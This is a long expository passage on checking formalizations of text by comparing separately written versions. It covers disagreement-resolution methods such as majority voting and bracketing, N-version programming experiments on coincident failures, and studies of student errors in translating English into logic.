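Differences in variable names can make equivalent formalizations appear to disagree. *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives two formalizations that are identical except that one names its variables x and y and the other a and b. A prover cannot match them until it is told which variables correspond. Ten variables allow 3,628,800 pairings, so for some statements the paper's program tries only those that pair the most similar names. If it misses the right pairing, two equivalent versions end up in different groups.

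If the example does separate the versions, the next step is to check the definitions. Two authors may write the same sentence about primes while only one of them defines 1 as prime. Replacing one definition with the other and repeating the comparison will show whether the definitions explain the whole disagreement. The questioner can then settle it by answering a smaller question, such as whether 1 counts as a prime, and every version should use the definition that fits the answer.

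Any remaining disagreement comes from a slip or an ambiguity. A good way to tell them apart is to give each author the case in plain words, without the formulas, and ask what the answer should be. An author whose answer contradicts their own version has made a slip. Li and colleagues give an example from GPT-4, which had to formalize the claim that 0.666… (with the 6 repeating) times 6 is 4. Two of its four attempts correctly used 2/3, but one used 0.66 and another 0.6666. Multiplying reveals the mistake, since 0.66 × 6 is 3.96. The author can correct a slip without seeing the other versions. The organizer then repeats the comparison, because the correction may contain a new mistake.

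If both authors stand by their answers, the question is probably ambiguous. Liu and colleagues mention "positive", which people sometimes use to include zero, and "the red light is on until the blue light comes on", which leaves open whether the red light then goes off. Audits cited by Clark and Katz found more than one legitimate reading for up to 48% of the sentences in collections used to test translation into logic.

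Only the questioner can resolve an ambiguity. Hall and Eiers had a model rewrite the text until new samples agreed, which ends the disagreement without anyone finding out what the questioner meant. Once the questioner has decided, every author should check their version against the decision, including authors who agreed with each other, since they may have picked a reading without noticing that there was a choice.

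### Putting the case to the questioner

The questioner should see the separating example as a plain case, not the competing formulas, because even experts easily miss small differences between formulas.

In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on database queries. Their system had OpenAI's Codex model write many candidate queries for a question in English, then searched for a small database on which the most likely candidates gave different results. Eleven non-programmers looked at the database and picked the right result.

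One question asked for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returned the names that appeared on both lists. The mistake is hard to spot in the code but obvious in a tiny database where Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The query returns "Alice", although neither student owns both.

On 240 questions, the non-programmers' choices led to the right query 75% of the time. This matched the accuracy of the database experts who had originally written the queries and beat Codex's first choice, which was right 59% of the time. The participants could also answer "none of the above", an option worth copying because all the versions may be wrong.

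There is some evidence against relying on examples. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding et al., 2026) argues that working out the right output for a large table or a crowded photo is tedious and leads to mistakes. The paper's tool instead asks multiple-choice questions about general behavior, such as whether a program given a table with several rows for the same user should return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original row. People answered these questions 38% more accurately than questions based on examples.

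This is a good reason to keep the cases small, but not to stop using them. Whether 2 + 2 counts as a way of writing 4 is a very easy question, and the tool's own questions often describe a particular situation, such as a photo of three people. General questions do cover more situations, since a questioner who says that 33 degrees is acceptable for the dialysis machine has not said whether 40 is. So it is sensible to ask about the case first and then for the rule behind the answer.

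People also make mistakes on easy cases. Zhong and colleagues therefore treated an answer as evidence that made some queries less likely, without ruling them out. In a cross-check, a second case that tests the same difference also guards against a mistaken answer. The organizer should not mention how many authors took each side, since that could sway the answer.

### Majority vote

One shortcut is to take the version that most authors wrote instead of asking the questioner. Li and colleagues' 2024 method does roughly this. It samples ten formalizations, groups those that a prover can show to be equivalent, and scores each based on the size of its group. A second score measures how closely the formalization, translated back into English, resembles the original text.

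When GPT-4 ranked its own attempts, it chose correctly 37.5% of the time on one set of mathematics problems and 32.9% on another. Choosing by group size alone raised these rates to 42.0% and 41.1%, and adding the second score raised them to about 45% and 44%. So voting helps when a program has to choose thousands of formalizations and nobody is available to answer questions. It works best against slips, because formalizations with different slips end up in different small groups.

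Voting works badly when many formalizations contain the same mistake. In one of Dai and colleagues' tasks, a program must return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Of 30 formalizations by one model, five were correct. The largest group was eight formalizations that shared an error, which was to always allow −1 as an answer. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, counting positions from 0, the right answer is 1, but the winning formalization would also accept a program that returns −1.

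A vote also produces a winner when every candidate is wrong. On a standard set of programming tasks, voting accepted a formalization for 73% of the tasks, but only 39% had a correct one among the initial candidates. Voting therefore accepted a wrong formalization for at least 34% of all tasks, nearly half of those with an accepted formalization. On a harder set, voting accepted one for 49% of the tasks, but only 13% had a correct initial candidate.

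Even a large majority of formalizations may reflect their writers' habits rather than the meaning of the text. Another task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside a second word, and its description doesn't cover the case where the word to be rotated is empty. When a model formalized the task in the usual way, the largest group, with 13 formalizations, returned "true" for the empty word, while a group of two returned "false". Dai and colleagues then repeated the task in their two special notations. All ten valid formalizations in one notation returned "true", while eight of ten in the other returned "false". The question and the model were the same each time, so the majority depended on the notation.

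The two dissenters in the first round had read the text in a different but legitimate way. A vote discards this information, although one question would show whether a minority has made a mistake or noticed a gap. The benchmark's official answer for this task is "true", so a vote would have picked the expected reading, but a user who wanted "false" would never have learned that there was a choice.

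### Bracketing the intended statement

Acar and Goldweber, whose method orders candidate formulas by strength, start from what someone will do with the formula. A company that enforces a security rule needs a formula strong enough to reject everything the rule forbids. A customer who relies on the company to follow the rule needs a formula weak enough to claim only what the rule guarantees. The intended statement lies between the two, and the method looks for the closest candidate on each side:

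1. A language model writes a set of candidates, and a solver groups the equivalent ones and works out which groups imply which.
2. Starting from the strongest group, the method considers each step to a weaker one. The solver describes the extra cases that the weaker formula allows, and the model judges whether all of them comply with the rule. If so, the method takes the step. Otherwise it stops, and the formula it has reached is the one to enforce.
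3. Starting from the weakest group, it considers each step to a stronger one, and the model judges whether the rule guarantees the extra requirement. The formula where this search stops is the one to rely on.

If both searches end at the same formula, the candidates and the background information settle the meaning. If not, the cases still in dispute are those that the weaker formula allows but the stronger one excludes. Either search can also end at several formulas, none of which implies another.

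#### The logging example

One AWS rule requires all methods in an API Gateway stage to have logging enabled. API Gateway is a service that passes requests from apps to the programs that handle them. A stage is a deployed copy of an API, and its methods are the kinds of request it accepts.

A model produced ten candidates, which fell into four groups of 3, 1, 2 and 4. They form a chain. The group of 3 is the strongest, followed by the group of 4, the single candidate and the group of 2. The two strongest groups are the ones in dispute:

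- **Group of 3:** the stage has at least one method, and every method has logging enabled.
- **Group of 4:** if the stage has any methods, every method has logging enabled.

A majority vote picks the group of 4 by a margin of one candidate. The two formulas differ only for a stage with no methods, which the group of 4 accepts and the group of 3 rejects.

The search from the top starts at the group of 3 and stops there, because the step to the group of 4 would admit stages with no methods, and the model finds nothing in the rule that makes these compliant. The search from the bottom climbs to the group of 4 and stops because the next step would add that a method must exist, which the model judges the rule doesn't guarantee. The formula to enforce is therefore the stronger one, from the group of 3, and the formula to rely on is the weaker one, from the group of 4. Whether a stage with no methods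 complies remains an open question.

According to Acar and Goldweber, AWS treats a stage with no logging configured as a violation, so the stronger reading is the intended one. This is hard to tell from the rule's wording. A logician would probably side with the group of 4, because a claim about "all methods" is normally true when there are none. Someone who knows how AWS applies the rule could settle it in seconds if asked about a stage with no methods. Acar and Goldweber acknowledge that comparing the two largest groups would also have identified the right pair here.

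#### When no candidate fits

The bracket can also point to a reading that nobody wrote down. In another example, a rule requires authentication for all requests to a payment service, and the company requires two independent layers of security. One candidate requires a certificate and a signed token, another requires a certificate and an approved network address, and a weaker one requires only a certificate. Either two-layer candidate is strong enough to enforce, but the certificate alone is the most that anyone can rely on, because the rule doesn't specify the second layer.

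The disputed cases have a certificate but lack the full protection of either named second layer. They raise the question of whether the second layer may be something else altogether, which no pair of authors had argued about. A vote could not have settled this question, because it could only have chosen among the candidates.

### How well the bracket worked

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 safety rules for AWS services, with ten candidates for each. They established what each rule allows by deploying configurations that followed it and others that broke it. All ten candidates were equivalent for 44 of the rules. The table shows the results for the other 20; "unsafe" means that the chosen formula admits a violation.

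| Method | Matches the expert's choice | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| A model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordering and bracketing | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A model judges each candidate separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row is informative because it uses the same model and background information as the bracketing method. When asked whether a whole formula was strong enough, the model approved unsafe formulas in five cases and rejected every candidate in six. It did much better when it only had to judge the difference between two neighboring formulas. This supports showing the difference to a human questioner, too.

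With only twenty cases, however, seeing no failures is compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%, and the difference between two unsafe choices and none could easily be due to chance.

A larger study used the same 64 rules and two altered copies of each. The candidates disagreed on 152 of these statements. The model had to produce ten distinct formalizations in one go, which made disagreement more common and group size less meaningful. The study is therefore not a fair test of voting. A language model reviewed the bracketing method's choices and flagged 13. The researchers inspected these and confirmed that three were unsafe choices caused by wrong judgments.

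In the other ten, none of the candidates was strong enough. The method should have reported this, but the program treats the strongest candidates as adequate, so it returned a formula that was too weak. Acar and Goldweber count these ten as abstentions, which gives a safety rate of 98%. A user of the program as built would get 139 safe formulas out of 152, or 91%. Even that may be too high, because nobody inspected the choices that the reviewing model did not flag.

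Two of the three wrong judgments concern a rule that a setting for encryption must be "ENABLED". The model treated capitalization as irrelevant and accepted "enabled", which does not turn encryption on. The third concerns a requirement for code placed directly in a configuration file, with the note "(Node.js and Python only)". The model read the note as limiting the requirement to those two languages. But AWS allows such code only in those languages, so the chosen formula accepts a Java program that cannot be deployed. Acar and Goldweber call the model's reading defensible. The model resolved the ambiguity on its own, and a question about a Java program would have exposed it.

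#### What the safety guarantee assumes

Acar and Goldweber prove that if every step the model approves is correct, the chosen formula is safe to enforce, even if the candidates are poor. Wrongly rejecting a step only makes the formula stricter than necessary, but wrongly approving one can let a violation through. The proof, which they checked in Lean, therefore shifts the risk to the model's judgments but doesn't remove it.

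They also tried to measure how reliable those judgments are. They took the expert's choice as the intended statement and used a solver to check the 30 steps that the model had approved in the 20 cases. The solver found 22 correct and one wrong, and could not decide the other seven. The wrong one did not affect the final choice. The model also gave the same answer all five times on about 86% of its judgments, but a model that misreads a rule may well do so every time.

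In the larger study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidates, judged the steps and reviewed the results. If it gets a rule wrong, it may write the wrong formula, approve it and then miss the error in review. Using a different model as the judge would help somewhat. For an important question, the person who asked it should be the judge, and would have to decide only a few plain cases.

Safety is also an incomplete measure of success, because a formula that forbids everything is perfectly safe. In the larger study, combining all the candidates into one very strict formula would have passed the main test on all 152 statements. The 18 matches with the expert's choice in the smaller study are better evidence that the method finds the intended meaning.

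All of these results concern statements on which the candidates disagreed. When all ten candidates are equivalent, every method returns the same formula. Acar and Goldweber publish no accuracy figure for the 44 rules where this happened, and they don't report an audit of the 24 statements in the larger study on which all candidates agreed. If all ten candidates shared an error on four of the 44 rules, the numbers in the table would not change.

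## What experiments with separately written programs found

Most of the evidence on how often separate authors make the same mistake comes from N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program for the same task and the majority output is taken as the answer. Researchers can run these programs a million times and count the *coincident failures*, the inputs on which two or more programs give a wrong output.

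A program can also fail in ways that a formal statement can't, such as by running out of memory, so the failure rates don't carry over to formalizations. The experiments are still useful because they show what kinds of mistake separate authors share, and what makes shared mistakes more or less common.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

To test independence, Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a Pascal program for a hypothetical antimissile system. Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and 18 were at the University of California at Irvine. The program receives up to 100 radar points and checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then uses the results to determine whether to launch an interceptor.

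Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the student could no longer change it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier project. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results, nearly all of them intermediate, differed from the gold program's. If one unusual radar event occurs every ten minutes, a million tests correspond to about twenty years of use.

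Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. The average program failed about 700 times in a million. But many of the failures coincided:

| Programs that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The total is 1,255 coincident failures. Some would occur even if the failures were statistically independent, so Knight and Leveson calculated how many to expect:

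1. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that no program fails on a given test is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).
2. The chance P₁ that exactly one program fails comes from the same probabilities, by adding up the 27 ways this can happen.
3. The chance that two or more fail is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Multiplied by a million tests, this gives about 126 coincident failures.

They then used the *z statistic*, which measures how far the observed count K lies from the expected count in n tests, in units of the typical chance variation:

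z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

The observed count is more than 1,100 tests above the expected count, and the typical variation is about 11 tests, so z is 100.51. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

The gap is even wider for larger groups of programs. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, three or more would be expected to fail together on fewer than one of the million tests, but they did so on 704. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and a program written 3,000 miles away in Irvine failed on all of them.

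Even so, about four-fifths of all the failures occurred when no other program failed. One especially faulty program accounts for half of the total, so this share is weak evidence about a typical pair of programs. But comparing the outputs would have exposed most of the wrong ones.

### The mistakes they shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs. By their preliminary count, about half involved two or more programs.

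One shared fault was a test for points on a line that omitted angles of 180 degrees. Another was that four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Cosines hardly change near zero degrees. The cosines of 0 and 0.1 degrees, for example, are 1 and about 0.9999985, so a comparison with limited precision may treat the two angles as equal.

Knight and Leveson offer two explanations for why so many faults were shared, and they do not blame the specification. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Or programmers may make many mistakes of their own but catch most of them with compilers and tests, leaving the misconceptions they share. The second effect could also occur in a cross-check of formalizations, because an author rereading one is more likely to notice a stray symbol than a mistaken belief.

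### The critics and the reply

The proponents of N-version programming objected strongly. Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" instead of their method. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered them point by point:

| Objection | Reply |
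|---|---|
| Nobody imposed development standards, so the programs may have been poor. | They failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. In an earlier experiment by Kelly the figure was 27%, though Kelly may have chosen harder inputs. |
| Two hundred acceptance tests are far too few for critical software. | These tests only screened programs for the experiment. The students had already done their own testing. |
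| The task was too small to allow much diversity. The specification had six pages, against 64 in a later experiment at UCLA. | The UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programs less room to differ. |
| A vote gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs are similar. | A system that produces no result has failed too. Voting on each result separately gave the same findings. |
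| The UCLA teams made only one identical pair of faults among the 82 found before acceptance. | Nobody at UCLA tested whether failures coincided, and quite different faults can cause failures on the same input. |

The reply convincingly defends Knight and Leveson's original conclusion, which was only that the failures of these programs were not independent. None of the objections accounts for a z of 100. The reply is less convincing on whether stricter methods would have produced fewer shared faults. Bishop reports that a later flight-control experiment, which used the UCLA method and much heavier testing, found only two similar faults, each in two of the 12 programs. A vote among three of those programs failed about one-thirteenth as often as a single program.

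Bishop also raises a better objection than any the critics made, which is that failures can coincide even when the underlying mistakes are unrelated. Many of the 15 launch conditions are true if at least one set of radar points satisfies them. If a program misjudges one set, the mistake stays hidden whenever another set satisfies the condition. When no other set does, the mistake becomes visible, along with every other program's mistakes about that condition. Bishop estimates that this masking could raise coincident failures in the launch task by a factor of ten to a hundred. Knight and Leveson observed about ten times the expected number, so masking could account for much of the excess, although it cannot explain why four people compared cosines.

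In a cross-check, comparing complete statements can hide mistakes in the same way, which is a reason to compare the parts of each version too.

### Twenty programs for NASA

The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a larger experiment that NASA organized, and Kelly was one of its authors. *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance* describes how 20 teams of two at four universities wrote programs to process readings from a set of motion sensors, recognize which sensors had failed, and compute the acceleration from the rest. In the main analysis, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991), Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues also found that the failures were not independent.

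According to *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, system testing revealed 61 distinct faults, seven of which appeared in similar form in several programs. Most of the seven were trivial and easy to find. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

Voting helped some groups of programs more than others. According to Bishop, three programs that vote fail on average a quarter as often as a single program. Depending on the operating mode, 60% to 80% of the possible groups of three got every answer right, but some groups with similar faults were barely more reliable than a single program.

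Two quite different faults also produced many coincident failures. Both were in the part of the program that detects broken sensors, so both tended to cause trouble when a sensor's status changed. This is a bigger problem for a vote, which needs a correct majority, than for a cross-check, where programs that are wrong in different ways still disagree and so give someone a reason to investigate.

### Two and a half million contest programs

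Experiments with 20 or 27 programs can't show whether the pattern holds for other tasks. To examine this, van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, used programs from a website where anyone can submit solutions to programming problems and have them marked automatically. The collection held more than 2.5 million programs for about 1,500 problems, written mostly by student-age people from around the world.

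Van der Meulen studied pairs of programs. A pair fails without warning only when both programs are wrong on the same input. If failures are statistically independent, adding a second program makes such failures ten times rarer when each program fails on one input in ten, and a million times rarer when each fails on one in a million.

The results were close to this prediction for unreliable programs, but for reliable ones the gain averaged only around a hundredfold, because the remaining faults were more and more correlated. This fits Knight and Leveson's suggestion that individual mistakes disappear first and common misconceptions remain.

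For one simple problem, 8,069 people got their first attempt wrong. Van der Meulen grouped together the programs that failed on exactly the same inputs. This produced 1,012 groups, but only a few contained many programs. Two programmers picked at random are therefore unlikely to share a rare mistake, and most shared failures come from a few common ones.

Writing the second program in a different language added little to the benefit of having a second program. The one clear exception was loops. Pascal programmers write "for i := m to n" and almost never got it wrong, whereas C and C++ programmers have to write out the starting value, the stopping condition and the step, and made many different mistakes. A notation can prevent a type of mistake, which is a better reason to choose a formal language carefully than to use several.

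The collection is large but less controlled than an experiment. Nobody knows whether the programmers talked to each other, the programs are tiny, and the judge reported wrong answers, so later attempts are corrections. But a result that holds across many problems usefully supplements experiments that each cover only one.

### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

Few teams could afford to repeat the 1986 experiment with human programmers. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI systems that write and test software on their own. They used five such systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with 23 language models between them. Each combination of system and model received Knight and Leveson's original specification and wrote the program once in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in total.

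Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers. On the million test inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. The programs had 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently (z = 29.2).

The agents' coincident failures were less than four times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students. This doesn't show that the agents did better, because the count gives equal weight to a test that two programs fail and a test that twenty fail. Most of the agents' coincident failures probably involved many programs.

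#### One mistake in many programs

The most common mistake occurred in two of the 15 conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) are almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

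Twenty-one programs failed at least once, which makes 210 pairs to compare. In 121 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The two programs came from different agent systems in 87 of the 121 pairs and were written in different programming languages in 81. A launch condition is either true or false, so two programs that misjudge the same condition give the same wrong answer. Comparing the programs in such a pair would probably have revealed no errors.

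The students' shared mistakes were easier to detect than the agents', because the students' algorithms differed and the same mistake often made their programs fail on different inputs. The agents seem to have shared the algorithm as well as the mistake.

#### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs, 17,296 in all, and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Of the groups, 11,844 (68%) had no failures, compared with 56% of the single programs. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

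The published counts are consistent with 18 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs. In that case, 5,406 groups of three would contain at least two of the 18, which would outvote the third program whenever it was right. Two other programs failing together on a few inputs would cause failures in another 46 groups, bringing the total to 5,452, exactly the number of groups that had failures.

If this is right, the 419 inputs account for an average of 157 failures per program before voting and 131 after. All other faults account for 230 before and almost none after. Voting therefore removed nearly all the failures that programs did not share, but only about a sixth of those shared by 18 programs. By the same arithmetic, cross-checking several models protects very well against individual slips but poorly against a mistake that many of them share.

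Ron and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment has limits. It covers one task, and each combination of agent, model and language made only one attempt. Knight and Leveson's paper has also been public for forty years, so the models may have learned about the task and some of its traps in training.

### Is the specification to blame?

Ron and colleagues give two different accounts of the shared failures. In their summary, they trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but in their detailed analysis they attribute most of them to the programs and call the circle calculation an incorrect shortcut.

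The detailed analysis is more persuasive. Whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius is a clear question with one answer, and a reader who answers a different question has made a mathematical mistake. Ron and colleagues found one real ambiguity, in two other conditions, where the specification leaves unclear which of two angles a program should compare with a limit. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision it changed some borderline results for programs written by one Gemini model. These results counted as failures because the reference program used the other angle.

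*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) lists ambiguous specifications among the causes of the shared failures in the 1986 experiment, although Knight and Leveson had ruled that out.

In other experiments, the specification was a major cause. Bishop describes an early project with three programs for a nuclear reactor, in which the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Programmers find their coding mistakes by testing, but someone who has misunderstood the specification will usually write tests based on the same misunderstanding. The two difficult faults in the NASA programs also came from ambiguous wording in the specification.

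The remedy depends on the cause. An organizer can fix an ambiguous text, and separate authors help to find the ambiguity if some of them read it differently. If the cause is a gap in the authors' knowledge, the organizer needs different authors.

It also affects how far the results apply to formal statements. An author who formalizes the circle condition can write "there is a point whose distance from each of the three is at most r". This needs no method for finding the circle, so the author cannot choose a wrong one. Many of the shared faults in these experiments were mistakes about how to compute something, and a formal statement often avoids that step. Its author can still misunderstand the text, so the experiments whose shared faults were attributed to the specification are more relevant to cross-checking.

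### Twelve models on 224 problems

Nogueira and colleagues tested many more tasks than Ron and colleagues, but used older and smaller models. In July 2026 they published results for twelve models, including GPT-OSS, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, on 224 medium-difficulty contest problems. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests and examined the rest.

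Their statistic compares two programs at a time and allows for how often each one fails. Suppose there are ten tests and each program fails two. If the failures fell at random, the programs would share 0.4 failures on average. If both programs fail the same two tests, the z statistic for the pair is 3.

The average over all pairs was 2.04, and about 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would explain. On extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed number, the average rose to 3.39. Part of the overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, which this calculation doesn't account for. That matters for proving that programs influence each other, but a cross-check is equally unable to detect a shared error whether two authors have the same habit or found the same thing difficult.

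What varied between programs made a large difference to the benefit of voting. Nogueira and colleagues measured this as a share of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed:

| Programs in a vote of three | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Same model | 27% |
| Different models | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% |
| Different programming languages | 44% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% |
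| Different styles of prompt | 44% |

Overall, a vote of five achieved 44% of the possible improvement, compared with 43% for a vote of three. When the programs came from the same model, a vote of five did slightly worse than a vote of three, at 24%. The best combination was GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least. It achieved 59% with three programs and 69% with five. At least for programs, these figures support the ranking of authors suggested earlier, in which another vendor's model adds more than another sample and a reworded prompt adds almost nothing.

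One of the three prompts told the models to find unconventional or creative solutions, but the programs they wrote still failed on much the same inputs.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. Programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying mistake. In one problem about whether values on a grid are connected, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size instead of looking at the layout. This variety helps a cross-check, because programs that share a misconception but fail in different patterns will disagree on some inputs.

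### Do several programs beat one good one?

Shared failures reduce the benefit of extra programs, but the extra programs may still be worth their cost. In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) interpreted the evidence as showing that several separately written programs are significantly more reliable than even a state-of-the-art single program, and argued that they pay for themselves in the long run where failure is expensive.

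Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, accept that voting improves reliability on average. They dispute Hatton's further claim that the advantage grows as programs get better. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst of Knight and Leveson's programs one at a time and recalculated the failure rates:

| Programs removed | Failures per million, one program | Failures per million, vote of three | Ratio |
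|---|---|---|---|
| None | 698 | 37 | 19 |
| Worst 4 | 191 | 26 | 7 |
| Worst 9 | 70 | 1.5 | 47 |
| Worst 15 | 17 | 0.2 | 92 |

Littlewood and colleagues take these data to support Hatton because the ratio is much higher at the bottom of the table than at the top. But the ratio first falls from 19 to 7, so even here the support is mixed.

The NASA data show the opposite trend. Eckhardt and colleagues tested their programs with different combinations of working and broken sensors. In the condition where single programs failed least, 38 times per million, voting only halved the failure rate. In a much harder condition, with 6,387 failures per million, it cut the rate by a factor of 64. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer the question. They conclude that the trend can go in either direction and that nobody can tell in advance which way it will go in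 a particular project.

Van der Meulen later found that adding a second program reduced undetected failures about a hundredfold among reliable programs. But the faults also became more correlated as the programs improved, a trend Littlewood and colleagues had warned about.

Others object to the comparison itself, because the money for three programs could pay for much more careful work on one. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports that Lui Sha analyzed this choice in 2001 for a project with limited time and money, and found that the single program was almost always better. Knight and Leveson similarly complained in their reply that almost none of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with spending the same resources on better testing or formal verification.

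Coding agents have made extra programs easy to write, but a single good program can still do as well as a vote among several. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98 on their measure of reliability, while the most reliable pairing of two models, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97 when its programs voted. Someone who needs only the best available output would therefore do better to use the best model alone.

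Unlike a vote, a cross-check is used to find answers that may be wrong. With only one program, however good, the questioner can't tell from its output which answers are wrong, but disagreement with a second program shows which ones to check. If the stronger author was right, the questioner has only spent a few minutes checking, whereas a vote might have replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

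## What separate formalizers have made of the same text

People and models that translate text into a formal language give more direct evidence about cross-checking than programmers do, but few researchers have set out to measure how often these translators make the same mistake. The largest collection of their translations comes from logic homework.

### Students translating English into logic

Students who use the textbook *Language, Proof and Logic* can send their answers to an automatic grader. For translation exercises, the grader uses a theorem prover and accepts any formula equivalent to a reference answer. *An Empirical Study of Errors in Translating Natural Language into Logic* (Barker-Plummer, Cox and colleagues, 2008) examines one exercise with twenty English sentences, most of them about the shapes and positions of blocks. For this exercise, 11,925 students sent in 148,681 wrong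 translations between 2000 and 2007. The grader's users came from about a hundred institutions in more than a dozen countries, so most of them had never met.

The sentence "a is a tetrahedron only if it is in front of b" means that if a is a tetrahedron, then it is in front of b. Of the 8,981 wrong translations of this sentence, 58% added the converse, that if a is in front of b, then it is a tetrahedron. Another sentence, "If a is a tetrahedron then it is in front of d", has the same logical form, but only 12% of its 1,361 wrong translations added the converse. The phrase "only if" seems to mislead people.

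If two people both get the "only if" sentence wrong, there is at least a one-in-three chance (0.58²) that they have both added the converse. But most people get it right, and this misreading appears in only about 7% of the students' more than 74,000 submissions, each of which covered all twenty sentences. An author who adds the converse will therefore usually be compared with one who has not, and the difference will show. The 58% and 7% figures both include submissions made after students had seen the grader's report, so neither is a rate for first attempts.

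Another sentence shows that people can share slips as well as misunderstandings. For "At least one of a, c, and e is a cube", 758 submissions contained the same wrong formula, which says that a, b or c is a cube. Presumably none of these students thought that "e" meant "b". Barker-Plummer and colleagues suggest that the students slipped into the common habit of listing letters in alphabetical order. Wrong letters accounted for 20% of the errors in sentences that skip a letter, compared with 4% in the others.

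The most common mistake, about a quarter of all errors, was swapping the two halves of an "if … then" statement. In "c is to the right of a, provided it is small", the condition comes second, so a student who translates from left to right gets the logic backwards. The mistake was more common in sentences where the correct formula reverses the English word order, but with only twelve sentences to compare, the difference was barely significant.

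All of these are errors by the textbook's conventions, because the book explains what "only if" means, but everyday English is less strict. Barker-Plummer and colleagues mention the promise "if you read this, I'll buy you lunch", which strongly suggests that there will be no lunch otherwise. A questioner who has never studied logic may well intend the converse too. The organizer of a cross-check can check by asking about a cube in front of b, which the textbook's reading allows and the other reading forbids.

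The grader's records have since grown to more than 4.5 million translations by 55,000 students, and Barker-Plummer, Cox and Dale released them to other researchers in *Student Translations of Natural Language into Logic*. In a part of the collection that covers simpler logic, *Using edit distance to analyse errors*, by Barker-Plummer, Dale and Cox, counted about 12% of 2.3 million translations as wrong. *Graphical Revelations*, by Etchemendy, Cox and colleagues (2008), found different patterns of error when students drew diagrams of what sentences described than when they translated sentences into logic. This is some support for including one author who works in a very different notation.

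### Students and researchers describing change over time

Engineers often use linear temporal logic to state how a system should behave over time. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, such as "always", "eventually", "in the next state" and "until". *Little Tricky Logic*, by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, studies how people misunderstand it. The research began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of the subject noticed.

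In three of the surveys, people translated the same kinds of sentence about colored lights or a toy locomotive. Two groups were students in a university logic course. The third was a group of 29 researchers, most of them in formal methods, the field that uses logic to check computer systems.

| Group | Translations into logic | Wrong | Wrong answers that fit another reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
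| Students, 2021 | 285 | 47% | 18 |
| Researchers, 2021 | 58 | 28% | 1 |
| Students, 2022 | 55 | 47% | 0 |

The last column shows how much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity, which is rarely measured. For example, "Blue will turn on" was supposed to mean that the blue light is on now or later, but some students took it to mean that the light is off now and will turn on later. Such readings account for about one in eight wrong answers in the first group and almost none in the other two, perhaps because Greenman and colleagues reworded some questions after the first survey. The remaining wrong answers were mostly real errors.

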